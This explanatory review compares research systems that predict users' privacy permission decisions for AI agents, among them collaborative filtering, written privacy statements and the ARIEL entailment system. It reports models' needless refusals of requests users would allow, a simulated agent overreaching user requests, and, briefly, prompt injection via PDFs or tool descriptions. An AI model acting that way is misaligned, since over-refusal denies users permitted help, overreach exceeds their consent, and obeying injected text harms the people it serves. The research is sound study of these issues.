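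The second method is collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar records. Online recommendation systems often use it. The software builds a network that links each user *u* to the requests *r* that *u* has answered. It gives every user and every request a list of numbers, *e*, and repeatedly averages each list with those of its neighbors in the network. People who answer alike end up with similar lists. The score for a new request is the dot product of two lists, meaning that the software multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

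*s*(*u*, *r*) = *e*ᵤ · *e*ᵣ

The software predicts "allow" if the score is above a threshold. Wu and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of refusals the software wrongly approves equals the share of approvals it wrongly refuses. In the example, if people with records like this user's mostly refused to give the booking app a passport number, her score will be low.

To combine the methods, the researchers add predictions from collaborative filtering to the language model's prompt, in the same format as a past decision. They include only predictions confident enough to keep both error rates below 5%, which covers 35% of requests. Including all of them made the combined model less accurate. (ARIEL, the system that Flemings and colleagues developed, instead checks whether a past judgment logically entails the new one.)

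One weakness of collaborative filtering is that it requires a central record of many people's decisions. In-context learning may be vulnerable to prompt injection. Brian Sathianathan, chief technology officer of Iterate.ai, told Help Net Security that an injection through a PDF or a tool's description could change what the model treats as necessary data. Wu and colleagues respond to this kind of concern by saying that collaborative filtering uses fixed labels for data types, so the wording of a request does not affect it. But the language model still takes that wording as input when it makes the final prediction.

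### Accuracy and unwanted disclosures

Wu and colleagues tested the model on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants. They divided the questions into five groups and predicted the answers in each group from the other four. The combined model got 85.1% right, compared with 84.4% for in-context learning alone and 83.3% for collaborative filtering alone.

An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between wrongly approving a request and wrongly refusing one. In 1,000 requests with the same proportions as the test data, the user would allow 693 and refuse 307. With the full history, the model would wrongly approve 15.2% of the 307, resulting in about 47 unwanted disclosures, and wrongly refuse 14.8% of the 693, or about 103 requests. The table repeats this calculation for shorter histories.

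| Past questions the model has seen | Accuracy | Unwanted disclosures per 1,000 | Needless refusals per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 94 | 238 |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 78 | 145 |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 65 | 114 |
| 3–12 | 83.7% | 57 | 106 |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 47 | 103 |
| *Approving everything* | 69.3% | 307 | 0 |

The first few questions help most, which is encouraging for a real product because few users would sit through a long setup. But most of the early improvement comes from fewer needless refusals. Unwanted disclosures fall more slowly, and about half remain at the end.

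Participants approved 69.3% of the requests (last row), so a program that approved every request would be more accurate than the model without history. The full model is about 16 percentage points more accurate than such a program.

The program that approves everything makes 307 unwanted disclosures, so nobody concerned about privacy would want it. The model without history makes 94, along with 238 needless refusals. If a user considers one unwanted disclosure as bad as *c* needless refusals, the total harm, measured in needless refusals, is 307*c* for approving everything and 94*c* + 238 for the model. The model is better when *c* is above about 1.1, which must be true for nearly everyone.

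The same calculation also gives an upper limit for *c*. With the full history, the model's weighted error is 47*c* + 103, compared with 693 for refusing everything, so refusing everything is better if *c* is above roughly 13. Leaking a hobby is not that bad, but leaking a Social Security number might well be. A developer therefore can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether the model is good enough for both.

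### The answers left out of the test

Wu and colleagues used only the "always" and "never" answers in the test, excluding "ask me next time" answers, whether yes or no. They also dropped participants who had given standing instructions in fewer than five questions. "Ask me next time" made up 55.5% of all answers about data that the task needed. The 85.1% therefore applies to the minority of decisions that people were ready to settle in advance, and it leaves out the people least willing to do so.

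The model can only predict "allow" or "deny", so when a user wanted the assistant to ask, either answer takes away a choice the user meant to keep. The researchers propose sending low-confidence cases back to the user, but did not test whether the model's confidence is low when people want to decide for themselves. The model could correctly predict, with high confidence, that someone would share a passport scan for a trip, even though that person wants to approve it each time.

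Participants might have chosen "ask me next time" only because they did not know Mira yet, but people in a different experiment also preferred to be asked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or accessing private information, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

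Asking users for permission did not protect them very well. The simulated agent in Yan's experiment sometimes went beyond what the user had requested. In the group with standing rules, 148 such actions went through, and users had personally approved 133 of them. Wanting to decide does not mean that users will decide carefully, so an imperfect predictor may still do better than a hurried user, though neither study compared the two directly.

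Two later papers reused the survey data and kept the answers that this test left out. Both tried to predict the choices of people whose past decisions the software had not seen:

- Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, counted "always share" as a yes and the other three answers as a no. Their best models reached an AUC of about 0.68. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen yes above a randomly chosen no, so guessing gives 0.5.)
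- Flemings and Annavaram kept all four answers separate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they told about each person's experience with AI and privacy attitudes, matched 42.7% of the answers. Always predicting the most common answer to each question matched 54.0%, although this method had an unfair advantage because it drew on the very answers it was predicting.

A person's background and general attitudes are evidently a poor substitute for their past decisions, and a better language model may not change this. o3-mini is now an old model, but Flemings and Annavaram found that larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference to their results. They did not give the models any past decisions, though, so a newer model might still use a person's history better than o3-mini did.

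### Answering only when confident

The researchers also let the model answer only when its confidence score was at least 0.91. Accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the model answered just 25.9% of requests. This is much safer than answering every request, but out of 1,000, the model would return 741 to the user and get about 15 of the other 259 wrong. How many questions this would spare users in practice depends on how the model treats requests where people want to be asked, and the test did not include any.

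Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better on both counts, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests. The language model therefore does not improve the most confident predictions. Its main advantage is that it can handle new kinds of data, which an agent will often encounter. Earlier assistants that predicted permissions covered as few as 15 data types, while this survey covered 142. But Wu and colleagues do not separately report the language model's accuracy on data types that no participant had seen, where an agent would need it most.

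### Whom and what the model predicts worst

The model's accuracy averaged 85.1% but varied widely between people. It was right every time for 12.7% of users and made no unwanted disclosures for 37.2%. Its accuracy averaged 69.7% for the 36 users it predicted worst and 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted AI, how often they used it, or how much they valued privacy. The badly predicted users had somewhat shorter histories, averaging 9.4 questions instead of 11.7, and their willingness to share data varied more between domains. One user was generally willing to share data in smart home, travel and health tasks but tended to refuse in social, finance and shopping tasks. The model predicted only 49% of this user's answers correctly, apparently because it applied what it had learned in one group of domains to the other.

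This is a serious problem for the whole approach because that user is behaving sensibly. Sharing health data with a fitness app while telling a shop as little as possible follows contextual integrity fairly closely. The model works best for people who treat all requests alike, and those people could manage with a single setting.

Collaborative filtering made predictions worse for unusual users. Its confident suggestions were right 99.5% of the time for the best-predicted users but only 89.5% for the worst-predicted, and the language model tended to follow even the wrong ones. When a user differs from everyone else, the filter still recommends a decision to the language model based on other people's preferences. Wu and colleagues expect a larger and more diverse set of users to help, since more people would then have a close match.

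Accuracy was lowest in the smart home (80.1%) and finance (81.5%) domains. The researchers attribute low accuracy to variation in people's choices, but smart homes don't fit that explanation, because most participants were completely consistent there. Most errors in finance were overly cautious, with the model refusing 28.3% of the requests that users would have allowed. The model was too permissive in the social domain, where it approved 23.3% of the requests that users would have refused, the highest rate of any domain. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model is more lenient in less sensitive domains, but participants gave social apps fewer standing permissions than apps in any other domain except finance.

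The model was least accurate on payment method details (59.1%), personal identification numbers (61.9%), travel history (63.2%) and employment details (63.6%). For payment details, it refused 87.5% of the requests that users had approved. An agent that regularly made this mistake would leave its user with unpaid bookings. These percentages probably rest on very few answers, as the figures for payment details would fit just 22 decisions, eight of them approvals.

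Wu and colleagues propose excluding the most divisive data types from automatic decisions as one remedy. Users would still decide on requests for passports, bank details and account credentials themselves, and the assistant would handle requests for data such as hobbies and music history, where it is nearly always right. But participants approved 98.5% of the music app's requests, so for data like that a developer could get almost the same result with one rule for everyone.

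## Privacy rules written in the user's own words

A model that learns from past decisions has very little information about a new user, but a written rule is available from the first request. The user can also read the rule, change it and take it to another assistant. It can be as short as "I prefer not to share data unless necessary". Language models make such rules practical because they can apply an ordinary sentence to a request the user never thought about, though they may not apply it as the user would have wanted.

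### Privi and the difficulty of writing rules

In 2025 Bingcan Guo, Zhiping Zhang and Tianshi Li presented Privi, a system that helps people write privacy rules for particular contexts. Users can try out their rules in a sandbox run by a language model, where mistakes have no real consequences. Getting users to express their rules was still hard. In a 2026 paper on which all three are authors, Guo and colleagues attribute this mainly to users' low awareness of privacy and the difficulty of creating scenarios whose risks people grasp intuitively.

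These two problems make each other worse, since trying out a rule only helps if the user notices when it fails. Suppose the rule is "never share my health information", and an agent reschedules a dinner by writing that the user "has an appointment at the fertility clinic that evening". The message contains no diagnosis, so a user testing the rule in a sandbox may not notice the disclosure and may leave the rule as it is. People miss this kind of disclosure in their own messages too. *Protecting Users From Themselves* (2025) found that even "privacy-conscious" chatbot users revealed sensitive information indirectly.

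Another obstacle is that people hesitate to test privacy settings for fear of exposing their data. An earlier sandbox, presented in *An Empathy-Based Sandbox Approach to Bridge the Privacy Gap* (2024), lets them take the perspective of an invented persona and see how personal attributes change a system's results. They can experiment safely this way, but someone still has to think of situations worth trying.

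Guo and colleagues argue that people often express their privacy boundaries through individual decisions, without stating comprehensive rules. They have since begun asking people to judge ready-made examples.

### Collecting statements and decisions

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tested whether a language model could work from a rough description instead of precise rules. They asked 307 smartphone users in the United States and Britain to imagine setting up an automated permission assistant. Participants spent about eight minutes answering four questions about how comfortable they were sharing personal information, how they weighed privacy against convenience, what they considered sensitive, and how they decided whom to trust. The researchers put each person's answers directly into the model's prompt as a privacy statement.

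Each participant then decided on 52 permission requests from well-known apps. Of these, 36 named only the app and the permission, such as Netflix and the calendar. The other 16 came with a short scenario and screenshots. The researchers divided the scenarios into three kinds:

- essential: the user wants to do something that is impossible without the permission
- sensitive: the request has no defined benefit, or is unrelated to the app or to what the user is doing
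- discretionary: everything else

After dropping answers such as "not sure", they had 14,682 decisions. Participants had refused about 56% of the requests.

Groschupp and colleagues first gave the requests, without any privacy statements, to six models that are now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Mistral Medium 3, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Across the 111 different requests, the models agreed with the majority of participants between 75% (DeepSeek-V3) and 86% (GPT-4.1) of the time. All six approved every essential request, as the majority did.

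GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six sensitive requests, while Grok and DeepSeek refused only three, apparently because they accepted plausible-sounding justifications. The majority of participants refused four. Agreement with the majority is a doubtful measure here, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 lost points for being stricter than most participants about requests that the researchers thought an app had no good reason to make.

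A model's agreement with the majority is a poor guide to how well it serves one person. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 80% of requests but with individual participants on only 66.5% of their decisions. More than three-quarters of participants agreed on only four of the 15 discretionary requests, so on the other 11, any single rule for everyone would have contradicted at least a quarter of them.

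### One vague rule and three requests

A personal statement is supposed to close that gap, but how far it can do so depends on the request. Three scenarios from the study show this for the rule "I prefer not to share data unless necessary". The figures cover decisions participants made themselves and decisions GPT-4o and Mistral made using each participant's own statement.

In the first scenario, a user presses the microphone button in ChatGPT to start a conversation, and the app asks for access to the microphone. The rule allows access because a spoken conversation requires it. About 92% of participants allowed access, and both models allowed it for nearly everyone.

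In the second, the language-learning app Duolingo offers three days of its "Super" subscription in exchange for the user's contacts. The lesson works without them, so the rule requires refusing. About 86% of participants refused, and the models again matched the majority in nearly every case.

The third request comes from the dating app Tinder, which wants the user's contacts so that it can hide the user's profile from people they know. The rule doesn't settle this request, because Tinder works without the contacts but needs them to hide the profile. Someone who values privacy could reasonably want either answer, since sharing the contacts would hide them from acquaintances but give Tinder other people's details. Participants favored refusing by 55% to 45%. Without a statement, GPT-4o allowed the request and Mistral refused it. With statements, each model matched only about six in ten participants,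 not much better than refusing for everyone.

More context would help in some unclear cases. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (2025) calls a context ambiguous when it lacks the details needed to judge a disclosure. Its system, Camber, simulates the clarifications an agent might get by asking the user or searching a database. But the Tinder scenario already states what the app wants and why. The missing information is what this user means by "necessary", which no database contains.

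When a user's rule doesn't cover a case, the decision depends on the model's own tendencies and the developer's instructions. Groschupp and colleagues told the models to "err on the side of caution" when unsure, but the models could still differ sharply. In another scenario, a user searches Airbnb for a place to stay in three months, and the app asks for the user's location. With the participants' statements in the prompt, GPT-4o refused this request for 88% of them and Mistral for 11%. Of the participants themselves, 29% refused. For this request, the choice of model affected the decision far more than anything most participants had written.

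Consulting several models would not necessarily fix this. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, compared how users and language models rated a model's responses for helpfulness and privacy protection. The models largely agreed with each other, but each model's ratings correlated poorly with those of the users, who often disagreed among themselves. Agreement among models can therefore be mistaken for certainty on questions where people disagree.

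### What the personal statement gained and cost

Across all 14,682 decisions, adding the statement raised GPT-4o's agreement with individuals by 3.9 percentage points and Mistral's by 2.5. The table converts the results into errors per 1,000 requests. An unwanted approval is a request the model allowed but the participant refused, and a needless refusal is the reverse.

| | Agreement with the individual | Unwanted approvals per 1,000 | Needless refusals per 1,000 |
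|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no statement | 66.5% | 164 | 172 |
| GPT-4o, with statement | 70.4% | 104 | 192 |
| Mistral, no statement | 67.4% | 101 | 225 |
| Mistral, with statement | 69.9% | 64 | 237 |
| *Refusing everything* | 56% | 0 | about 440 |

For GPT-4o, the statements prevented about 60 unwanted approvals but led to 20 more needless refusals. That is worthwhile for anyone who considers an unwanted approval at least a third as bad as a needless refusal, which should include nearly everyone.

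The statements also made both models refuse more often. GPT-4o went from refusing about as many requests as the participants did to refusing nearly nine more in every hundred. Mistral already refused about 12 more in every hundred than the participants, and the statements raised this to about 17. This may be because people sound more cautious when they describe their attitudes than they are when an app asks for something. The model may also take a sentence such as "I'm careful with my photos" more literally than its author meant it.

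On sensitive requests, however, Mistral became more permissive. The share of decisions where it allowed something the participant had refused doubled from 4.4% to 8.8%. Groschupp and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to people's statements that they were very liberal with permissions. A sweeping "I don't mind sharing" can evidently lead the model to allow a pointless request it would ordinarily refuse, even when the person who wrote the statement would have refused it too.

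Individual results varied widely around the averages. One person's agreement with the model rose by 54.6 points when the model received their statement, and another's fell by 33.3. Personalized GPT-4o's median agreement with participants was 71.7%, but individual agreement ranged from 22%, which is worse than random guessing, to 100%. Without statements, GPT-4o's lowest agreement with any participant was 38%.

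Writing more helped only slightly. The correlation between a statement's length and the model's agreement with its author was 0.18, so length accounts for about 3% of the variation between people. Someone who wants to allow or refuse everything can say so in a sentence. It also made little difference whether people filled in a form or talked to a chatbot that asked follow-up questions, or whether the questions were about phones or about sharing in general. Groschupp and colleagues think the last result suggests that general statements might also work for AI agents, though they tested only phone permissions. They also assumed that no app would try to manipulate the model, which isn't a safe assumption for an agent that reads web pages and emails.

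### Statements that contradict choices

To find out why personalization helped some people and harmed others, Groschupp and colleagues read the statements of the ten participants who gained most and the ten who lost most. Those who gained had written strong statements, such as "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs", and followed them, approving or refusing nearly every request. Some of those who lost had written equally strong statements but did the opposite, whether they had said they would grant permissions or refuse them. Others had given balanced answers and made mixed decisions, which gave the model little information to use.

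This supports the objection that people's stated rules can contradict their choices, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. Twenty people from the two extremes are weak evidence about the other 287, and nobody has yet systematically compared all the statements with the decisions.

Participants' survey decisions did not always match the permissions that some of them reported granting to apps on their own phones. Of 472 granted permissions that the survey also asked about, participants allowed 77% in the survey. For camera access, they allowed only 64%. Some may have granted the rest of the access without thinking, or for a purpose the survey left out. In either case, even a perfect reading of someone's statement could not match both their survey answers and their phone settings where the two differ.

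If a user's statement and choice conflict, it isn't obvious that the choice should take precedence. People who argue for delegation assume that users often decide carelessly, and a statement written in a calm moment may be closer to what they want. Groschupp and colleagues have some evidence on this. During their survey, GPT-4o used each participant's statement to decide on the same requests, and participants saw up to eight of its decisions with a short justification. In the 611 cases where one allowed access and the other refused it, participants sided with the model 49% of the time and rejected its decision 42% of the time. They sided with it in 60% of the cases where it was stricter than they had been, but in only 27% of those where it was looser.

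Groschupp and colleagues use these changes of mind, along with their own judgment of the essential and sensitive requests, to estimate that the model succeeded 79% to 99% of the time, depending on the kind of request. That estimate seems too high, because participants saw an argument for the model's answer and none for their own. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the argument was right or merely persuasive. A fairer test would show some participants an equally fluent argument for the opposite decision. If half of them accepted that too, the changes of mind would be weak evidence of what people really want.

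The researchers' judgment about which sensitive requests users should refuse is also open to dispute. Airbnb's request for a location was one of the six they thought users should refuse, yet 71% of participants allowed it. Counting all of those participants as mistaken means judging their choices by an expert's boundaries instead of their own. That is reasonable for a security tool but a strange way to measure personalization.

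### Correcting the rule and asking when unsure

The best argument for stated rules is that users can see what the software has been told about them and correct it. A list of past decisions is harder to read, and a score calculated from other people's choices is harder still. Participants cared about this. When they rejected one of GPT-4o's decisions, their most common reason (42%) was that it had not properly considered their personal preferences. But users can't tell from reading a rule how a model will interpret it. Someone who writes "unless necessary" learns how the model interprets "necessary" only when it makes a decision and explains it.

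Users' corrections to such decisions have helped only a little so far. Groschupp and colleagues found 71 participants whose comments on the model's decisions contained concrete, usable advice, and added those comments to the prompt. Agreement rose by one percentage point. Unwanted approvals fell by 6.6 points, but needless refusals rose by 5.6. Adding eight of a person's past decisions to the statement, without the comments, left agreement about the same or slightly lower and also made the model more cautious. The argument for stated rules depends on users rewriting their statements after seeing how the model applies them, but participants in this study only corrected individual decisions.

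The remaining safeguard is to ask the user when the model is unsure, but whether this works depends on the model. GPT-4o's confidence correlated moderately (0.51) with the share of participants who made the same decision. GPT-4.1's confidence showed no such relationship, and GPT-5 did not provide the necessary probabilities.

Groschupp and colleagues report that personalized GPT-4o could handle 64% of requests without a single unwanted approval if it allowed access only at 100% confidence and refused at 50% or more. But the error rates imply that GPT-4o refused roughly 64% to 65% of all requests to begin with, so nearly everything it handled at this setting must have been a refusal, and it made no unwanted approvals because it approved almost nothing. Out of 1,000 requests, it would refuse about 640, including some 190 that the user would have allowed, and pass the other 360 or so back to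 the user. People who mostly want protection from apps might accept that, but an agent that has to give a restaurant a phone number to get a table would be asking its user about almost every booking it did not abandon.

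## Inferring a new decision from past ones: the ARIEL system

A language model has to work out what a written rule such as "not unless necessary" covers. A past decision covers far fewer cases, but it can sometimes settle a new request by logic alone. Someone who gave a bank their full Social Security number to open an account would presumably give the same bank the last four digits for the same purpose. Flemings and colleagues built a system called ARIEL (Agentic Reasoning with Individualized Entailment Logic) around inferences like this.

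One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. ARIEL answers a request only if the user's earlier decisions entail an answer, and otherwise it asks the user. Unlike Wu's model, it does not use other people's decisions.

### How ARIEL reaches a decision

ARIEL describes each request by the five parameters of contextual integrity and then works in five steps:

1. Before any request arrives, a language model reads the user's past decisions and sorts the possible values of each parameter into levels. Data types run from least to most sensitive, senders from most to least authority to share the data, and recipients from most to least trusted. Conditions run from the strongest safeguards and most relevant purpose to the weakest. The subject is always the user, so it needs no ranking.
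2. When a request arrives, ARIEL selects the past requests that differ from it in at most one parameter.
3. The language model assigns the two differing values to levels.
4. ARIEL applies two fixed rules. An approval carries over to a new request at the same level or a lower one. A refusal carries over to a new request at the same level or a higher one.
5. ARIEL counts the approvals and refusals that carried over and follows the majority. If there is no majority, or nothing carried over, it asks the user.

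The model bases its rankings on the user's past decisions where it can. If a user approved sending something to their parents but refused to send it to friends, the model has to put parents at a more trusted level than friends. Where past decisions don't settle a ranking, the model uses general norms, such as that people usually trust family more than acquaintances.

Suppose the model has put the last four digits of a Social Security number at level 3 and the full number at level 4:

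- The user let a bank have the full number to open an account, and the bank now asks for the last four digits. The new request is at a lower level, so the approval carries over and ARIEL shares the digits.
- The user refused to give a hospital the last four digits for an appointment, and the hospital now asks for the full number. The new request is at a higher level, so the refusal carries over.
- The user refused to give the hospital the full number, and it now asks for the last four digits. Neither rule applies, because a person can object to giving the whole number without minding about part of it. ARIEL asks the user.

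The last result depends on the ranking giving the four digits and all nine separate levels. If the model puts both under "sensitive personal information", every decision about one applies to the other, so approval to share four digits counts as approval to share all nine. The model's instructions require separate levels only for values that the user has already treated differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking for one smart-home user had just six levels for every kind of data, so models probably often merge values this way.

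A single ranking also can't reflect how sensitivity depends on the recipient. Flemings and colleagues give the example of someone who would rather tell a parent their Social Security number than their income, but feels the opposite way about a friend. If the ranking treats the number as more sensitive, permission to tell a parent the number entails permission to tell them the income. If it treats income as more sensitive, permission to tell a friend the income entails permission to tell them the number. Either way, ARIEL makes a disclosure that this person would object to.

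### The surveys behind the test

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two existing surveys. In one, reported in *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants*, Abdi, Zhan and colleagues asked people how acceptable it would be for a voice assistant's provider to share their data. In one scenario, the provider shared a user's email content with a partner so that the assistant could read the emails aloud. The other survey was about students' data, such as a professor telling parents about poor grades. It had 1,400 questions in all and more than 450 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to privaci.info's *HCOMP Dataset*.

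The test used 500 people from the smart-home survey and 302 from the education survey. For each person, 60 answers served as the history and another 10 as new requests, making 5,000 smart-home and 3,020 education requests. People had approved 35% of the smart-home requests and 46% of the education requests.

Neither survey was designed to find personal boundaries. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) used the education survey in *Learning Privacy Expectations by Crowdsourcing Contextual Informational Norms* to discover norms that a strong majority shared. The ARIEL test treats the student as the user, but the sender was someone like a professor or a registrar. A respondent who objected to a teaching assistant showing a student's grades to classmates may have been judging how universities should behave, rather than setting a limit for their own data.

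The researchers also dropped neutral answers from the smart-home survey and answers from the education survey saying that a question made no sense. This leaves out some of the cases an agent would most need to recognize, where a person had no clear view.

### General norms against personal history

Flemings and colleagues compared ARIEL with four simpler methods. In two of them, the language model judged requests by general norms, either its own or a short list taken from the original survey. In the other two, the model received the person's 60 past decisions (in-context learning), and only one of these allowed it to answer "undetermined".

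They measured the results with an F1 score, calculated separately for approvals and refusals. For approvals, precision *P* is the share of the model's approvals that the user also approved, and recall *R* is the share of the user's approvals that the model found:

*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For example, users approved 1,765 of the smart-home requests. The scores imply that GPT-5, using its own sense of norms, approved about 530 requests, and that users agreed with about 310 of those. Its precision was therefore 59%, but its recall was only 18%, which gives an F1 score of 27%. These are GPT-5's scores for each method, in percent:

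| Method | Smart home, approvals | Smart home, refusals | Education, approvals | Education, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own sense of norms | 27.1 | 78.3 | 62.9 | 55.6 |
| List of norms from the survey | 58.4 | 71.1 | 51.2 | 69.2 |
| In-context learning | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.0 | 82.9 |
| In-context learning, may abstain | 80.0 | 91.1 | 74.4 | 83.2 |
| ARIEL | 87.4 | 94.2 | 84.8 | 89.2 |

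Personal history was clearly more useful than general norms. The same was true for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the other two large models in the test. All three models are now old, but the advantage probably doesn't depend on their age, since even perfect knowledge of norms can't show where one person departs from them.

In the education data, a list of norms even lowered Gemini's score for approvals, from 60.1 to 38.5. All six acceptable examples on the list involved the student's consent, so the model may have treated sharing without consent as unacceptable.

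The comparison would have been fairer if it had included the majority's answer to each question. Answers from a model that guesses at norms, or uses only a few of them, are a poor substitute for what most people said, especially in a survey known for strong agreement.

### Where the 40.6% comes from

The paper's main claim is that ARIEL reduces the F1 error for approvals by up to 40.6% compared with in-context learning (39.1% in the preprint). The 40.6% figure comes from GPT-5 on the education data, where in-context learning with the option to abstain scored 74.4 and ARIEL scored 84.8. They fell 25.6 and 15.2 points short of a perfect score, and (25.6 − 15.2) / 25.6 = 40.6%.

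But the two scores cover different sets of requests. GPT-5 judged 2,961 of the 3,020 requests, while ARIEL judged only 1,603 and left the other 1,417 to the user. A system that can leave nearly half the requests to the user should get a higher percentage right on the rest.

Flemings and colleagues measured plain in-context learning on the 1,603 requests that ARIEL judged and got an F1 score of 82.0. ARIEL's lead on the same requests is therefore 2.8 points, or about 16% less error. F1 scores are hard to picture, so the table below uses them to estimate how many of GPT-5's decisions were wrong.

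| Method | Education: judged | Education: wrong | Smart home: judged | Smart home: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 3,020 | about 620 | 5,000 | about 650 |
| In-context learning, may abstain | 2,961 | about 600 | 4,921 | about 605 |
| In-context learning, only where ARIEL gave a judgment | 1,603 | about 225 | 3,810 | about 320 |
| ARIEL | 1,603 | about 200 | 3,810 | about 300 |

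The rankings and rules prevented only about 20 mistakes in each survey. They helped Gemini more on the education data, where ARIEL scored 84.1 for approvals, compared with 78.7 for in-context learning on the same requests. On the smart-home data, Gemini and Claude did practically as well without them.

Most of the improvement comes from handing requests back to the user. In-context learning would have got about 400 of the 1,417 education requests that ARIEL handed back wrong, so a user would answer about seven questions to prevent two mistakes. Handing back requests at random would take nearly ten, which makes ARIEL only modestly better than chance at picking out the harder requests. It did better on the smart-home data, where the requests it handed back were about three times as error-prone as those it decided itself.

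Whether seven questions are worth it depends on the kind of mistakes each method makes. In-context learning made roughly 620 mistakes on the education data, of which only about 130 were unwanted disclosures and the rest were needless refusals. The published scores don't allow the same breakdown for ARIEL, so its users can't tell how often it would share something they wanted to keep private.

ARIEL also raised the score of Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a phone, by 13 points on the smart-home data and 17 on the education data. Running the model on a phone would let people keep their history on their own device. But for Gemma, Flemings and colleagues did not compare the two methods on the same requests, so it is unknown how much of this gain comes from asking more often.

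### Knowing when to ask

A simpler design would let the language model decide when to ask. This worked badly for GPT-5, which abstained on only 59 of the education requests, and for Gemma, which never abstained on them. Gemini did much better, abstaining on 695 requests and preventing about one mistake for every 2.2 questions, compared with one for every 2.8 when it ran ARIEL. ARIEL still left fewer mistakes, about 230 instead of 390, because it asked almost twice as often.

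Telling a model to ask the user may not change much either. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, tested two smaller models with an instruction to ask when unsure. Their scores rose by three and four points, which was not statistically significant. Telling them not to bother the user lowered both scores by four points, a statistically significant drop. Developers who want fewer interruptions should probably not put that instruction in the prompt.

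ARIEL's method is more predictable, but it detects missing precedents rather than hard decisions. If an advertising company wants a user's bank details and nothing in the history is close enough, ARIEL has to ask the user, even though almost anyone would refuse. It can also approve a request because of one old approval when the user would have preferred to decide personally. The surveys didn't let people say that they wanted to be asked, so the test can't show how often this would happen.

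According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, it is an open question when a system should ask the user rather than infer an answer. The system in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) is cautious and never infers answers. It pauses the agent and asks about any new disclosure that the user's permissions don't cover, such as emailing a particular file to a particular person. This avoids wrong inferences, but brings back the frequent prompts that delegation was supposed to end.

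*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (2026) proposes that when the agent asks the user a question, it explain what it is unsure about and why this matters given the user's preferences. When past decisions conflict, ARIEL can show the user which ones, so it has material for such an explanation.

ARIEL also has to ask more often when the history contains fewer near matches. When the history was cut from 60 decisions to 20, ARIEL could settle far fewer requests, though its approval score on the smart-home data fell by only 3.4 points with Gemini, compared with 8.8 for in-context learning.

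Near matches are probably much rarer outside a survey. These surveys combined fixed lists of data types, recipients and conditions, so many questions differed in a single item. Real requests vary more. Suppose a user gave one restaurant a phone number "to confirm the booking", and another restaurant now wants it "to hold the table". Both the recipient and the wording of the purpose have changed, so ARIEL can't use the earlier decision unless other software recognizes the two purposes as the same.

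### Faulty rankings and contradictory answers

Flemings and colleagues examined 20 of the mistakes that ARIEL made with Gemini on the smart-home data:

- Ten came from faulty rankings, typically because the history mentioned a recipient such as "housemates" only once or twice.
- Five came from assigning a value to the wrong level. Conditions caused particular trouble because they combined a purpose with a safeguard.
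- Five came from contradictory histories.

Of the 20 mistakes, 15 began with the language model's work, though 20 is too few for reliable proportions. The rules are sound, but any error in the ranking carries through to their result.

In-context learning made different kinds of mistakes. In 14 of another 20 mistakes, the model wrongly treated two things as equivalent. For instance, it assumed that someone who shared contacts with parents and close friends would also share them with housemates. In five others, it refused because it found no close precedent, when it should have answered "undetermined".

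One argument for ARIEL is that a user can trace each answer to particular past decisions and levels, and so could find the faulty ranking of housemates and correct it. A language model's explanation of its own answer is less dependable. When the researchers had the models reason before answering, in-context learning got worse, partly because the reasoning included false statements about the user's preferences. But nobody has yet built an interface for checking ARIEL's rankings, or tested whether people would use one.

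Some people's past decisions contradict each other, which is a problem for any method that learns from them. One person refused to let a finance app have their bank details for making transactions, but accepted the same disclosure when no purpose was given. ARIEL and in-context learning both predicted a refusal in the second case, which was the reasonable inference. Each person in that survey answered about 180 questions, so some contradictions may come from inattention.

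Other contradictions may make sense to the person concerned. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the ARIEL paper, describes a system that condenses a person's past answers into a short written description. The system correctly predicted up to 87% of answers in the same smart-home survey, about as many as GPT-5 did from 60 raw decisions. The descriptions also show why some people are hard to predict. One person shared health data and camera status with neighbors for safety reasons but never with siblings, though the siblings could have the person's voice history. This is coherent if neighbors are the ones who can come over in an emergency, but ARIEL would have to rank either neighbors or siblings as more trusted.

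Fawaz and colleagues also doubt that an agent should copy every decision it can predict, since some people share data only because they feel they have no choice. The researchers suggest pointing out inconsistencies to users and asking what they really want, though this would miss someone who always shares data for that reason.

### Changing preferences

People's limits also change over time, and some participants in the survey for *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) expected privacy controls to keep up with changes in their lives or thinking. ARIEL cannot detect such changes. Its vote gives old and recent decisions the same weight, so if three past approvals and one new refusal all bear on a request, it approves. A user who has changed their mind must refuse often enough to outnumber their earlier approvals. They may not get the chance, because ARIEL no longer asks about requests it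 can settle from past decisions. Flemings and colleagues suggest occasionally asking the user to confirm such decisions, which would mean more questions for the user.

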